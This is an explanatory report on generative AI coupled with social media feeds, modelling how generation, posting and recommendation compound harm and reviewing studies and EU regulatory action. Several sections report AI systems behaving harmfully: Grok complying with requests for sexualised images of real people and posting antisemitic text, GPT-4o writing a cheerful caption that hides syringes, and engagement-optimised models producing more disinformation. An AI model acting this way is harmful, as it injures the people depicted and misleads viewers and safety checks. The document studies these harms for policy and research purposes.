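# Generative AI inside social media platforms: how generation, posting and recommendation together change harm

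## What it means to put a generator inside a platform that distributes its output

Generative AI systems turn a request, usually written, into new text, images, audio or video. Social media platforms host what people post and decide which posts each user sees. For some years most people used the two separately, making a picture with one company's tool and uploading it to another company's network. Since 2025 several companies have combined them. On X, formerly Twitter, a user can write a public reply asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter a photo. The altered photo appears as a post in the same thread, and X's software may then show it to people who follow neither party.

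X is a coupled product, meaning that one operator runs the generator, the platform where its output appears and the system that recommends posts. With a separate generator, only the user sees the output until they post it somewhere. People made fake nudes and false news pictures with separate generators before any platform built one in, so a harmful picture on a coupled product is not by itself evidence that coupling increases harm. The case against coupling depends on whether it leads to more harmful material, or more people seeing it, than a separate generator would.

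### How a recommender system works

A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees. Early social networks made little use of one. Users saw posts from the accounts they subscribed to and, once resharing was introduced, posts that those accounts reshared. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a third stage, which TikTok took furthest. In this stage, the software picks posts by predicted interest, and whom the user follows matters little.

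Most large feeds now work in roughly the same way. Scoring every post for every user would take far too long, so the system first makes a quick, rough pass to select candidates. Narayanan says there are usually a few hundred. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced X's "For You" feed through code that X published in 2025, found about 1,700. Some candidates come from accounts the user follows and the rest come from strangers, so a generated picture can reach people who don't follow its maker.

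A model then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or linger on each candidate post. It bases these predictions mostly on what people with similar histories did when they saw similar posts. X (2026) lists fifteen such predictions in the notes to its feed code, including the chance that the user will mute the author or report the post.

To order the candidates, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and sorts the posts by the total:

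score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … + w(report) × P(report)

Reports, mutes and blocks carry negative weights, so a post that is expected to annoy viewers ranks lower. The ranking depends heavily on the weights chosen. Bekavac and Mayer note that in the weights X documented in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Under that rule, a hypothetical landscape that 5% of viewers will like and 0.1% will reply to scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.077. A hypothetical humiliating edit of a celebrity's photo that only 2% will like but 0.5% will reply to, many of them to object, scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.155 and ranks higher. Enough predicted reports would reverse the order. Outsiders cannot tell what weights X used after that, because the 2025 code names 30 weights but gives them all a default of zero, and X has not published the values it uses.

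Finally, the system learns from how users respond. LinkedIn's engineers describe this process in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). The training examples are past showings of posts to members, each labelled with what the member did, whether a like, a comment, a share or a long pause. LinkedIn keeps only a random tenth of the showings that drew no click. When users linger on a post, similar posts therefore score higher later. In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, objected in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender, the tendency of such a feed to lead a user ever further into one kind of content.

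The score has no term for whether a picture is true or whether the person in it agreed to it. Those factors affect distribution only through viewers' reports and separate filters, such as the one X runs near the end of the process to remove posts it has classed as spam, violence or gore.

### Four steps become one

For sexualised images of real people, coupling changes first of all how much work the abuser has to do. The term for such material is non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery, or NSII: AI-made sexualised depictions of a real person that someone produces or shares without that person's consent. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, list four steps that making and spreading it used to take:

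1. Get a capable tool, typically a "nudifier" app or website, or a specially tuned model.
2. Find a photo of the target and upload it.
3. Generate the fake in private.
4. Post the result on some public channel.

Finding a source photo, making an image from it and distributing the result each used to take some money, skill or effort. Some argue that on X, one public reply does all three. Because Grok is built into X, the source photo is already there, or the user attaches it to the request. Grok's answer is a public post, so making the image also distributes it.

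The old gap between the third and fourth steps also gave the person making the image time to reconsider, and gave a second company the chance to refuse the upload. A reply bot allows neither. The bot's account posts the image, which can appear directly beneath the target's own post, where the target's friends and followers are reading. But the operator of a coupled product has the request, the source photo and the result before publication, and also controls who sees the result afterwards. Nobody had this combination before, because the maker of a separate tool doesn't control distribution and a network that receives an upload doesn't have the request or the source photo.

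"One step" exaggerates slightly. Three quarters of the NSII conversations that Fontana and colleagues found involved two or more kinds of edit, and some users made follow-up requests when the first result disappointed them. X also restored a barrier in January 2026, when it limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. More importantly, Fontana and colleagues infer the collapse of four steps into one from the product's design, and they did not compare X with a separate generator. Their analysis gives a reason to expect more harm but no estimate of how much.

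### Four forms of coupling

Grok's replies are only one way to join a generator to a feed. The joins differ mainly in where the decision to publish falls.

X users have been able to tag Grok in posts and get public replies since March 2025, as heise online reported in *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. Asking Grok for something in a public thread therefore also publishes its response. xAI added image editing in December 2025.

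YouTube linked generation and distribution more loosely, by adding a creation tool to an existing app. At an event on 16 September 2025, it announced that Veo 3 Fast, a video generator from Google DeepMind, was coming to Shorts, its section for short videos (Google, *Made on YouTube 2025*, 2025). According to YouTube's *Unpacking the magic of our new creative tools* (2025), users can make clips with sound for free on their phones. Generating a clip and publishing it are still separate steps, but publishing now takes only a few more taps, and generated clips compete with filmed ones for viewers.

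On 30 September 2025, the day it published *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI launched the Sora app, a feed of only AI-generated videos. It closed the app on 26 April 2026. All the videos came from OpenAI's own model, and a recommendation algorithm served them in a vertical scroll, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Officially Launches Video Generator Sora 2, Now With Social Feed*. OpenAI's *Sora 2* advertised that users could also remix one another's videos, so they could go straight from watching a clip to making one. Because a single generator supplied the whole feed, its refusals could in principle cover everything in it. OpenAI relied on this in *Sora feed philosophy*, which promised guardrails that would stop harmful generations "from the start".

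The fourth form puts a generative model on the ranking side, and the example is X again. Musk has said that the feed has been "purely AI" driven since November 2025, according to Social Media Today, and X released the code on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*. The ranker, which X calls "Grok-based", borrows the architecture of Grok-1, an earlier language model that xAI released openly, but it outputs probabilities of likes and replies instead of text. The Grok chatbot does not choose the posts. Grok the language model does appear elsewhere in the feed's code, however. Bekavac and Mayer found code in the 2025 release that attaches 13 Grok labels to each post, some of which are used in filters for spam, gore, violence and adult content. That layer is off by default in the published version, and nobody outside X knows whether it runs.

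A generative ranker could in theory favour generated posts without anyone intending it. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, cite work suggesting that search and ranking systems built on language models may place machine-written content higher. The models in that work take the content itself as input, whereas X's ranker learns from engagement histories, so the effect may not apply to it.

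On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok's deployment on X and extended an older one into X's recommender system (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The extension covers X's switch to a Grok-based ranker, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). Whether Grok and X count as one service is disputed. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, and X left Grok out of all three of its annual risk reports. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examines the legal and technical ties between Grok and X and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that it belonged in the reports.

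### Share, volume and exposure

People debating whether such products are harmful often quote a "harm rate", which can mean different things. Harmful share is the fraction of a generator's outputs that are harmful. Harmful volume is the number of harmful outputs made in a given period. Harmful exposure is the number of times people see harmful outputs in that period. Volume equals total output times share, and exposure equals volume times the average number of views per harmful output. The maker of a separate generator can directly affect share and volume, while the operator of a coupled product also drives exposure through its recommender.

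The three can move in different directions. Here is an invented platform over three months:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images made | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harmful share | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Harmful volume | 30,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Average views per harmful image | 200 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmful exposure | 6 million | 2.5 million | 10 million |

In February the operator tightens its filter and ranks suspect images lower, while the tool becomes popular. The harmful share of images falls and volume rises, but people see harmful images less often. In March the operator tightens the filter again and some users leave, but the recommender promotes a few of the harmful images that get past the filter. The company could truthfully announce that its harm rate had dropped by five sixths since January, even though people saw harmful images two thirds more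 often.

The March example is less contrived than it looks, because a few posts collect most of the views on any large platform. Narayanan cites a study in which the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos drew 76% of the account's views. Ten images with 900,000 views each would account for nine million of March's ten million views.

The share of harmful output depends on what it is measured against. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 conversations, from February and March 2026, in which a user asked Grok for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. That is 3.05% of the 50,041 image conversations they could analyse, or 2.94% excluding the 57 in which the requester claimed to be the person shown. It is also about 0.07% of the two million Grok conversations they collected, most of which contained no generated image. The users who made these requests were 4.2% of those who asked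 for images. All of these figures are correct, but a critic and a company spokesman would cite different ones. As Fontana and colleagues point out, 3% of a very large output is a large number. They did not measure resharing, so their study provides little evidence of how many people saw the images.

The most important measure depends on the harm. An intimate fake can injure the person in it even if only a few colleagues see it, so volume matters even when views are low. A false news picture does very little harm if nobody sees it.

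### Which harms researchers have measured

The evidence is far better for sexualised images than for anything else. In addition to the Delft study, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made millions of sexualised images after the December 2025 update, and a smaller audit covered 43 incidents.

Most research on Grok and false news studies it as a fact-checker. In their review of work on Grok, Fontana and colleagues describe an analysis of 1.6 million fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search engine. It found that the two agreed to a significant degree with each other and with Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections. This is mildly encouraging about the quality of the answers, but it doesn't show how many false posts people make with Grok or how far those posts travel. The evidence on extremist text is largely press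 reports of real incidents, such as Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, which don't show how often Grok produces such text. The review cites no studies of self-harm content.

Limited access to data is part of the reason. X refused the Delft team's request for data under the DSA, so the researchers used ten accounts to repeatedly read Grok's public replies page. That method captures public images well but misses private use, deleted posts and view counts. The material is also hard to judge. Three annotators working from the same instructions did not always agree on whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person, and deciding whether a news item is false or a post encourages self-harm takes even more context.

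The gap matters because the four-step argument fits some harms better than others. An abuser who wants a fake nude needs a photo of the victim, and the platform is full of people's photos. Someone who wants to spread an invented news story needs no source photo and could always paste text from a separate chatbot into a post in seconds, so coupling saves them much less work. Any harm it adds there would have to come mostly through the feed.

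## Models of how generation, posting and ranking multiply harm

The idea that coupling generation, posting and recommendation adds harm depends on two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the stages multiply, so exposure rises in proportion to the number of harmful requests the generator grants, the share of results that become public, and the average number of viewers each public result draws. The second is that the stages form a feedback loop, because some viewers copy what they see and make their own requests.

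Engineers distinguish open loops from closed loops, and *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction to software that makes decisions about people. In an open loop, each part passes its result to the next, so a fixed number of initial requests produces a fixed amount of harm. In a closed loop, the final result returns as an input to an earlier part, and the total harm depends on how strong that feedback is. A nudifier app whose users keep the pictures to themselves is close to an open loop. Grok's public replies could form a closed loop, since anyone who sees an edited photo can ask for another in the same thread.

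### Loop gain

Four quantities describe one trip around the loop:

- p is the share of harmful requests that the generator fulfils.
- s is the share of outputs that become public.
- v is the average number of viewers per public output, counting people who reach it through reposts.
- c is the share of viewers who go on to make a similar request.

On average, one harmful request produces p outputs, of which p × s are public. Those draw p × s × v viewings, which lead to p × s × v × c new requests. That last product is the loop gain, R:

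R = p × s × v × c

Suppose Q people make a harmful request without having seen anyone else's result. Their requests cause Q × R copies, those copies cause Q × R² more, and so on:

total requests = Q + QR + QR² + QR³ + … = Q / (1 − R)

The short form on the right holds only when R is below 1. Multiplying the total by R moves every term one place along and drops the Q at the front, so the total minus R times the total equals Q. Rearranging this gives the short form.

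The same formula is standard in research on how posts spread. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) applies it to chains of retweets. A Hawkes process is a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The branching factor is the average number of events that one event directly triggers, and loop gain is the branching factor for harmful requests. If the branching factor is below 1, an event that arrives from outside starts a chain with an average size of 1 / (1 − branching factor).

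Total requests rise faster as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.2 to 0.3 increases them by about 14%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles them. A small product change can therefore have a small or large effect, depending on how close R already was to 1.

### An invented example

This hypothetical example assumes 1,000 initial requests, a generator that fulfils 80% of them, 50 viewers per public output, and 2% of viewers making a similar request. On a coupled product that publishes every output, s is 1 and R is 0.8 × 1 × 50 × 0.02 = 0.8. With a separate generator whose users post one output in twenty, s is 0.05 and R is 0.04. The other rows of the table change one control at a time on the coupled product.

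| Case | R | Total requests | Outputs | Viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate generator (s = 0.05) | 0.04 | 1,042 | 833 | 2,083 |
| Coupled product (s = 1) | 0.8 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Coupled, p halved | 0.4 | 1,667 | 667 | 33,333 |
| Coupled, v halved | 0.4 | 1,667 | 1,333 | 33,333 |
| Coupled, c halved | 0.4 | 1,667 | 1,333 | 66,667 |
| Coupled, p and v both halved | 0.2 | 1,250 | 500 | 12,500 |

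The coupled product has 96 times as many viewings as the separate generator. Publishing every output instead of one in twenty accounts for a factor of 20. The loop accounts for the remaining factor of 4.8 by raising the number of requests from 1,042 to 5,000.

Outputs, by contrast, rise only by the factor of 4.8. Publishing a picture doesn't create another picture, so unless viewers copy one another, the coupled product in this example makes as many fakes as the separate one. The claim that coupling increases the number of intimate fakes, and not just their audience, requires evidence that either copying is common or convenience raises Q. The argument that four steps became one is a claim that convenience raises Q. Requests, outputs and viewings are all proportional to Q, so if ease of use doubled the initial requests, it would double all three and leave R unchanged.

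The example also gives both products the same filter, which understates the harm from many separate tools, since a dedicated nudifier refuses nobody. If p is 1 and s stays at 0.05, the separate tool makes 1,053 fakes and draws 2,632 viewings. The coupled product would have to refuse nearly half of all harmful requests to make no more fakes than that, and 95% of them to draw no more viewings. So a well-filtered coupled product could make fewer fakes than an unfiltered separate tool but still draw more viewings.

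### When the gain is above 1

If c rises from 2% to 3% in the example, R becomes 1.2. The 1,000 initial requests lead to 1,200 copies, then 1,440, and about 6,200 in the tenth round. The total grows without limit. *Expecting to be HIP* (2016), which applies a Hawkes model to popularity on social media, notes that the expected total is infinite unless conditions in the network change.

They change partly because the people who might copy run out. Suppose each of them makes the request once and then loses interest. When a sixth have done so, only five sixths of the potential copiers are left, and the gain has fallen to 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. Requests decline from then on. By the standard formula for an epidemic that starts with a few cases, the trend dies out after about 31% of the potential copiers have taken part. It may end sooner if the operator tightens the filter or the feed fills up.

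A period above 1 would therefore look like a steep rise followed by a fall. The surge in sexualised Grok images after December 2025 may have been such a period, but a burst of publicity that sent thousands of curious people to the tool at once would produce much the same curve with hardly any copying.

### Where a control does most

In the table, halving either p or v cuts viewings sixfold. Half of the viewings disappear directly. The rest of the cut comes from the loop, because R falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and each initial request then leads to 1.67 requests in total instead of 5, a threefold reduction.

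Stricter refusals leave 667 fakes in existence, while lower ranking leaves 1,333 because it acts only after a picture has been made. For intimate fakes, the number made matters in its own right, which favours stricter refusals. For a false news picture, the choice makes little difference in the model. An operator might reasonably prefer lower ranking in that case, since a mistaken refusal blocks a harmless request altogether, while a mistaken demotion only reduces how many people see a harmless picture.

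Halving c reduces viewings less, because it works only through the loop. An operator might do it by removing a button that invites viewers to remix what they have just watched. This would be an easy and effective change on a product with a gain near 1, but it would achieve almost nothing where hardly anyone copies.

The operator could also cap the distribution of suspect images, which can help when a few images get most of the views. Suppose that of every 100 public outputs, 99 get 10 views each and one gets 4,010, so the mean, v, is still 50. A cap of 1,000 views would affect only that one output, yet v would fall to about 20 and R to 0.32. Viewings would drop to roughly 23,400, fewer than after halving p, though about 1,170 fakes would remain. This assumes that people who see a viral post are as likely to copy it as people who see an obscure one, which nobody has established.

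### Slower loops: the ranker and the creators

Copying can take minutes. Other loops run over weeks or months and change p, v and c themselves, as operators retrain their software and people learn what gets attention. In the example, suppose viewers linger on edited photos of celebrities, so each retraining of the ranker gives such posts 10% more viewers. R rises from 0.8 to 0.88, then 0.97, then 1.06. Once R passes 1, the problem grows instead of dying out.

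The ranker learns only from posts it selected. For Pagan and colleagues, this type of loop exists only if the new training data depend on the system's own decisions. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a toy example in which a film recommender that keeps learning from its own suggestions wrongly concludes that two users share the same taste and starts to recommend the same things to both. A recommender that suggests films at random does not make this mistake. The paper proposes estimating how a user would respond to an item if shown it, separately from the system's past reasons for showing it.

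Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied how far such a loop can shift a person's interests. They call a user's interests degenerate if those interests drift without limit from where they started. In their simulation, a recommender repeatedly showed one artificial user five items out of 100. Clicking an item shifted the user's interest in it by a small step, and ignoring it shifted the interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. Over 5,000 rounds, every recommender except a random one soon narrowed to five items. Interests drifted fastest when the recommender was given the user's exact interests, and more slowly with two learning algorithms that kept trying unfamiliar items. They drifted slowest, but still drifted, when items were chosen at random.

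Jiang and colleagues found that a steady supply of new items protects best against drift, because no single item then gets shown endlessly. A built-in generator can supply new posts without end, but this may not protect users. The protection worked only for recommenders that explored or chose at random. With perfectly informed recommenders, drift continued however fast the pool grew, and a larger fixed pool made it faster because it contained more items with a strong pull. An "item" in their theory can also be a whole category, so a thousand variations on the same humiliating edit may count as one item. These results come from theory and one simulated user, and real rankers have far less information than the perfectly informed one.

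AI-written text is also changing the data that rankers use. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes how this text enters a recommender when users polish their own reviews with AI and when platforms offer drafts or generate reviews themselves. Such text can help the recommender learn, but it can also strengthen the bias towards items that are already popular.

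Creators adapt to what the feed rewards. Pagan and colleagues call this kind of strategic behaviour an "adversarial" feedback loop, even when creators have no ill will. A large study of LinkedIn posts, *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026), found that AI-assisted posts contained more explicit requests to comment, share and follow. A ranker that weights replies heavily favours such posts, and other users can see that they do well.

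Competition for attention may also worsen the generator's output. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. In the social media setting, engagement rose by 7.5%, while disinformation rose by 188.6% and promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3%. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. The effects may differ in size with real users, but the experiment shows that optimising a generator for engagement can make it less truthful.

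### When the generator learns from the platform

An operator that owns both a generator and a social network can train the generator on the network's posts, or let it read recent posts as it answers. Generated posts then become part of the generator's future input. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such situations. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the thing predicted, as when a bank judges a borrower risky, charges a high interest rate and so makes default more likely.

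Their simplest example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the coin would land heads 70% of the time if nobody forecast it, and that each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% raises the chance of heads by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 70% then raises the chance to 74%. Retraining on the new data gives a forecast of 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and both soon settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues write the amount by which this final forecast exceeds 50% as μ / (1 − ε), where μ is the coin's own lean towards heads (here 0.2) and ε is its sensitivity to the forecast (also 0.2). The expression has the same form as Q / (1 − R) because, in both cases, each round of influence adds a fixed fraction of what the previous round added.

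Announcing 83% instead of the resting point would give the forecaster a lower squared error, the usual measure. That announcement pushes the coin to about 77%, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. The analogous worry for a feed is that an operator who judges its ranker by how well it predicts clicks may gain when users' tastes narrow.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model, with a threshold set by the mathematical shape of the error measure. Beyond that threshold, it may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, so retraining flips the forecast between 0 and 1 forever. A fashion that viewers drop as soon as the feed promotes it would behave similarly. The proof also assumes an error measure with a single, well-defined lowest point. Training large neural networks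 generally doesn't meet this condition, so the proof doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle for the models that platforms use.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested whether audience feedback can change a language model in a lasting way. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, they trained one copy of a model on feedback from a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and another copy on feedback from an audience of 90% Republicans. Across three families of models, the two copies then chose different answers to between 12% and 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree strongly. The effect grew with the amount of feedback. When the researchers instead drew all the feedback from the general population, disagreement between the copies of a smaller model fell from about 32% to under 4%.

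The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test and the feedback was synthetic, but the result matters for a coupled product because its generator may learn mostly from the users of one network. If those users reward cruel jokes, p could rise even if the operator never decides to relax the rules. Pooling feedback from a wider public would counter this.

*OneFeed* (2026) describes a feed in which one generative model produces search queries and codes that stand for existing posts, then learns from users' clicks, skips and time spent. The model doesn't write posts, but the same signals could be used to train one that did. That system could respond to a successful post by making more like it, without any person having to copy it.

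Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) suggest in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that conversational AI in general may tighten feedback loops of this sort. An ordinary feed can only choose among existing posts and must infer a user's reasons from clicks. A chatbot can reshape the content itself and draw on what users say about their wishes and fears, memory of earlier sessions, and conversations about unrelated parts of their lives. They present this as a hypothesis about design and did not measure its effect. It concerns private advice and persuasion more than public images. For a product that combines a chatbot with a feed, the hypothesis suggests that a person's requests to the chatbot could give the feed more information about that person than months of scrolling, if the operator let the feed use them.

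### How well the assumptions hold

The formula Q / (1 − R) treats every viewer as equally likely to copy, which the best data on Grok contradict. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 confirmed cases to 839 users. Most of these users appeared once, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56.2% of cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3%, an average of more than 30 each. Someone requesting a thirtieth fake probably isn't prompted by a stranger's post, so such requests belong in Q, and attributing them to copying would overestimate R. Suspending a few accounts could also prevent more cases than the average per user would imply. However, the public posts of those few users may be what prompts the one-time requesters, and the data can't settle that.

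The formula also keeps v fixed however many fakes there are. Feeds have limited space, so the four-thousandth fake is less likely to reach 50 viewers than the first. The example's viewing figures are therefore too high once the loop is running fast. Keeping v fixed matters less for the number of outputs in a slow loop.

The model also leaves out moderation after posting, but this is easy to add. Removing a picture lowers v by stopping further views, and faster removal lowers it more. Rizoiu and colleagues build into their retweet model the observation that most resharing happens soon after posting. If half the views come in the first hour, removal after an hour halves v, and removal after a week barely changes it. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images in 1,436 of 51,477 conversations, possibly because users deleted them or X took them down. Even if X removed them all, nobody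 outside the company knows how many people had already seen them.

The weakest assumption is that the stages are independent, so that a control on one does not affect the others. The study of LinkedIn posts found that an author's AI-assisted posts drew more comments and reactions than the same author's other posts, so a generator may raise v as well as s. Creators also respond to rules. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents an economic model in which viewers value labelled AI content less, and creators weigh that loss against the risk that the platform catches them hiding their use of AI. A label that lowers v for honest creators can therefore push others to conceal their use of AI. A coupled operator has an advantage in detecting this because it knows which posts came from its own generator, but it loses that advantage when users switch to another company's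 generator.

Filters can also fail together. If a check at the generator and a check in the feed each miss 10% of harmful images independently, only 1% get past both. But if both checks use the same underlying AI model, they may well miss the same images, and then the second check adds almost nothing.

### Harm that begins inside the recommender

Generative software in the ranking stage can also cause harm when nobody has made a harmful request, a case the loop formula leaves out. Herlihy and colleagues at Pinterest sort these harms into three groups.

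**Representational harms** occur when a system depicts a group offensively or wrongly infers who someone is. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended men's clothes when asked for fashion suggestions for a 25-year-old stock trader.

**Quality-of-service harms** occur when a system ignores something the user needs it to consider. The researchers told GPT-4o not to mention users' sensitive attributes and gave it the search "outfits for women 50+". It returned searches for wardrobe staples that would suit almost anyone.

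**Semantic misalignment** means that the generated text doesn't match the material it describes. The software may invent claims or dwell needlessly on a person's ethnicity or other group membership. Sanitization, in which a cheerful description hides harmful content, is the form that matters most for a coupled product. In one test, GPT-4o was asked to caption a photo of used syringes among litter and to be positive where possible. Its caption left out the syringes and invited readers to "join the movement for a cleaner, healthier planet". Without the instruction to be positive, GPT-4o described the scene accurately.

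If a later safety filter checks the caption but not the photo, it won't flag the post, and the feed may promote it because the description is pleasant. A well-meant instruction at one stage has then made a safety check at another ineffective. Herlihy and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each output with its input. Their cases illustrate what can happen, but not how often.

The same reasoning applies to intimate images. Many of the edits Fontana and colleagues found would look innocuous from the written request alone, such as a change of camera angle or fabric, and in some cases the user attached one picture of a person and another of a costume. To tell what happened, someone has to see the photo, the request and the result together.

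### What anyone has measured

For Grok's public replies, s is 1 by design. Fontana and colleagues screened only conversations that contained a generated image, so their sample excludes outright refusals and p is unknown. Without view counts or resharing data, v is also unknown. The quantity c is the hardest to measure, because that requires knowing what each requester had already seen.

Counts over time can't separate requests people make on their own from those prompted by earlier ones. A steady 100 harmful requests a day could come from 100 people acting on their own, or from 20 such people with an R of 0.8 accounting for the rest. Fontana and colleagues found cases throughout their 37-day study, usually at a low single-digit percentage of image conversations, which is consistent with either explanation.

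A sudden change in controls would be more informative. If nobody copies, halving p halves outputs. If R is 0.8, the same change cuts them to a sixth, as in the table. X tightened its rules on 9 and 14 January 2026, but Fontana and colleagues began collecting data on 19 February, so they had no earlier period for comparison.

The cleanest test would be for X to hide Grok's edited images from a random group of users for a few weeks, then compare the share of them who later asked for similar edits with the share among everyone else. The difference would give a direct estimate of c, and the company's logs would supply p and v.

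## Experiments on AI writing tools and on feed ranking

Researchers outside X cannot change its systems or read its logs, so each of their experiments changes either the AI tools people have or the order of posts in their feeds, but not both. The first kind shows how much a built-in tool changes what people post, and the second shows how much ranking changes what they see.

### AI tools in small discussions

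Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, built a discussion site modelled on Reddit and recruited a representative sample of 680 Americans to use it. They put participants into groups of five. Each group held three ten-minute discussions, on cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. At random, a group got either no AI or one of four tools, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

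- a chat assistant in a sidebar, which participants could consult up to eight times per topic
- conversation starters, which offered ideas for answering a particular comment
- feedback on a draft comment before posting
- three ready-made replies to a comment, one agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing

All four tools made comments longer. With the chat assistant, the average rose from about 19 words to 29. People who had the chat assistant or the ready-made replies also became more likely to say that AI would draw them into online discussions. Conversation starters made participation more even within a group.

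Comments drew more dislikes with every tool. Groups with the chat assistant or conversation starters rated one another's comments as less informative and lower in quality than the control groups did. Møller and colleagues also report that, with every tool except the ready-made replies, participants gave lower ratings to the replies they received. The evidence for this is weaker, because in a regression that adjusts for age, party and other traits, only conversation starters clearly lowered the ratings, by 0.29 points on a five-point scale.

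Comments written with a conversation starter had about 35% higher odds of getting a reply, and the other tools made no clear difference. But participants chose when to use a starter, so the randomisation doesn't cover this comparison. The same problem affects the claim that AI lowers the quality of a conversation even for people who don't use it, because everyone in a treated group had the tool and the non-users chose not to use it. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because members of a group react to one another and the experiment therefore compares about 136 groups, or roughly 27 per condition.

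The experiment suggests that a built-in tool gets people to write more and that readers like the result less. This drop in quality is a much milder harm than a fake nude. Each group read a single shared thread, so no recommender could have spread the worst comments or buried them.

### A title generator on a live video platform

*The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment that did involve a recommender, run with a leading Asian short-video platform for two weeks in August 2023. The platform gave a random half of about two million people who posted videos a tool that used a few frames of each upload to propose an editable title. Viewers of this platform hardly notice titles, which appear in small type at the bottom of the screen, but the recommender uses them to work out what a video is about.

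Videos from people with access to the tool got 1.6% more watches and 0.9% more viewing time. A watch counted only if it lasted seven seconds, or the full length of a shorter video. Zhang and colleagues estimated gains of 7.1% and 4.1% among people who used the proposed titles. Most of the effect came from videos that would otherwise have had no title. Beforehand, 61% of videos had a title, and the tool made having one 41% more likely. Across 93.6 million recommendation sessions, the platform predicted likes, shares and follows more accurately for videos from the group with the tool.

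A generator can therefore raise v, the average audience of a post, just by giving the ranker more information about the post. The videos in this experiment were ordinary, but an accurate machine-written description of a humiliating picture could in principle help a recommender find the people most likely to enjoy it. The 1.6% may overstate the gain for the platform as a whole, because both groups' videos competed for the same viewers and some of the extra watches may otherwise have gone to the control group's videos.

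### What engagement ranking adds to a chronological feed

Platforms have long known that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people using them. Several have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. These tests compare a chronological feed with one ranked by the company's full formula, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. They also don't capture any effect on the people who write the posts.

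Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants then rated all of them in shuffled order.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average algorithmic tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets were also more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and readers said these tweets left them feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard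 deviations.

Participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall (0.06) but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (0.18), so the algorithm did not always give people what they would have asked for. Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the same tweets by whether participants wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. If the same holds for cruel edited photos, a feed ranked by stated preferences might still show them to people who enjoy them.

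That study captured a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment with 4,965 active US users over about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one and paid them to stay on it. Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts on both feeds.

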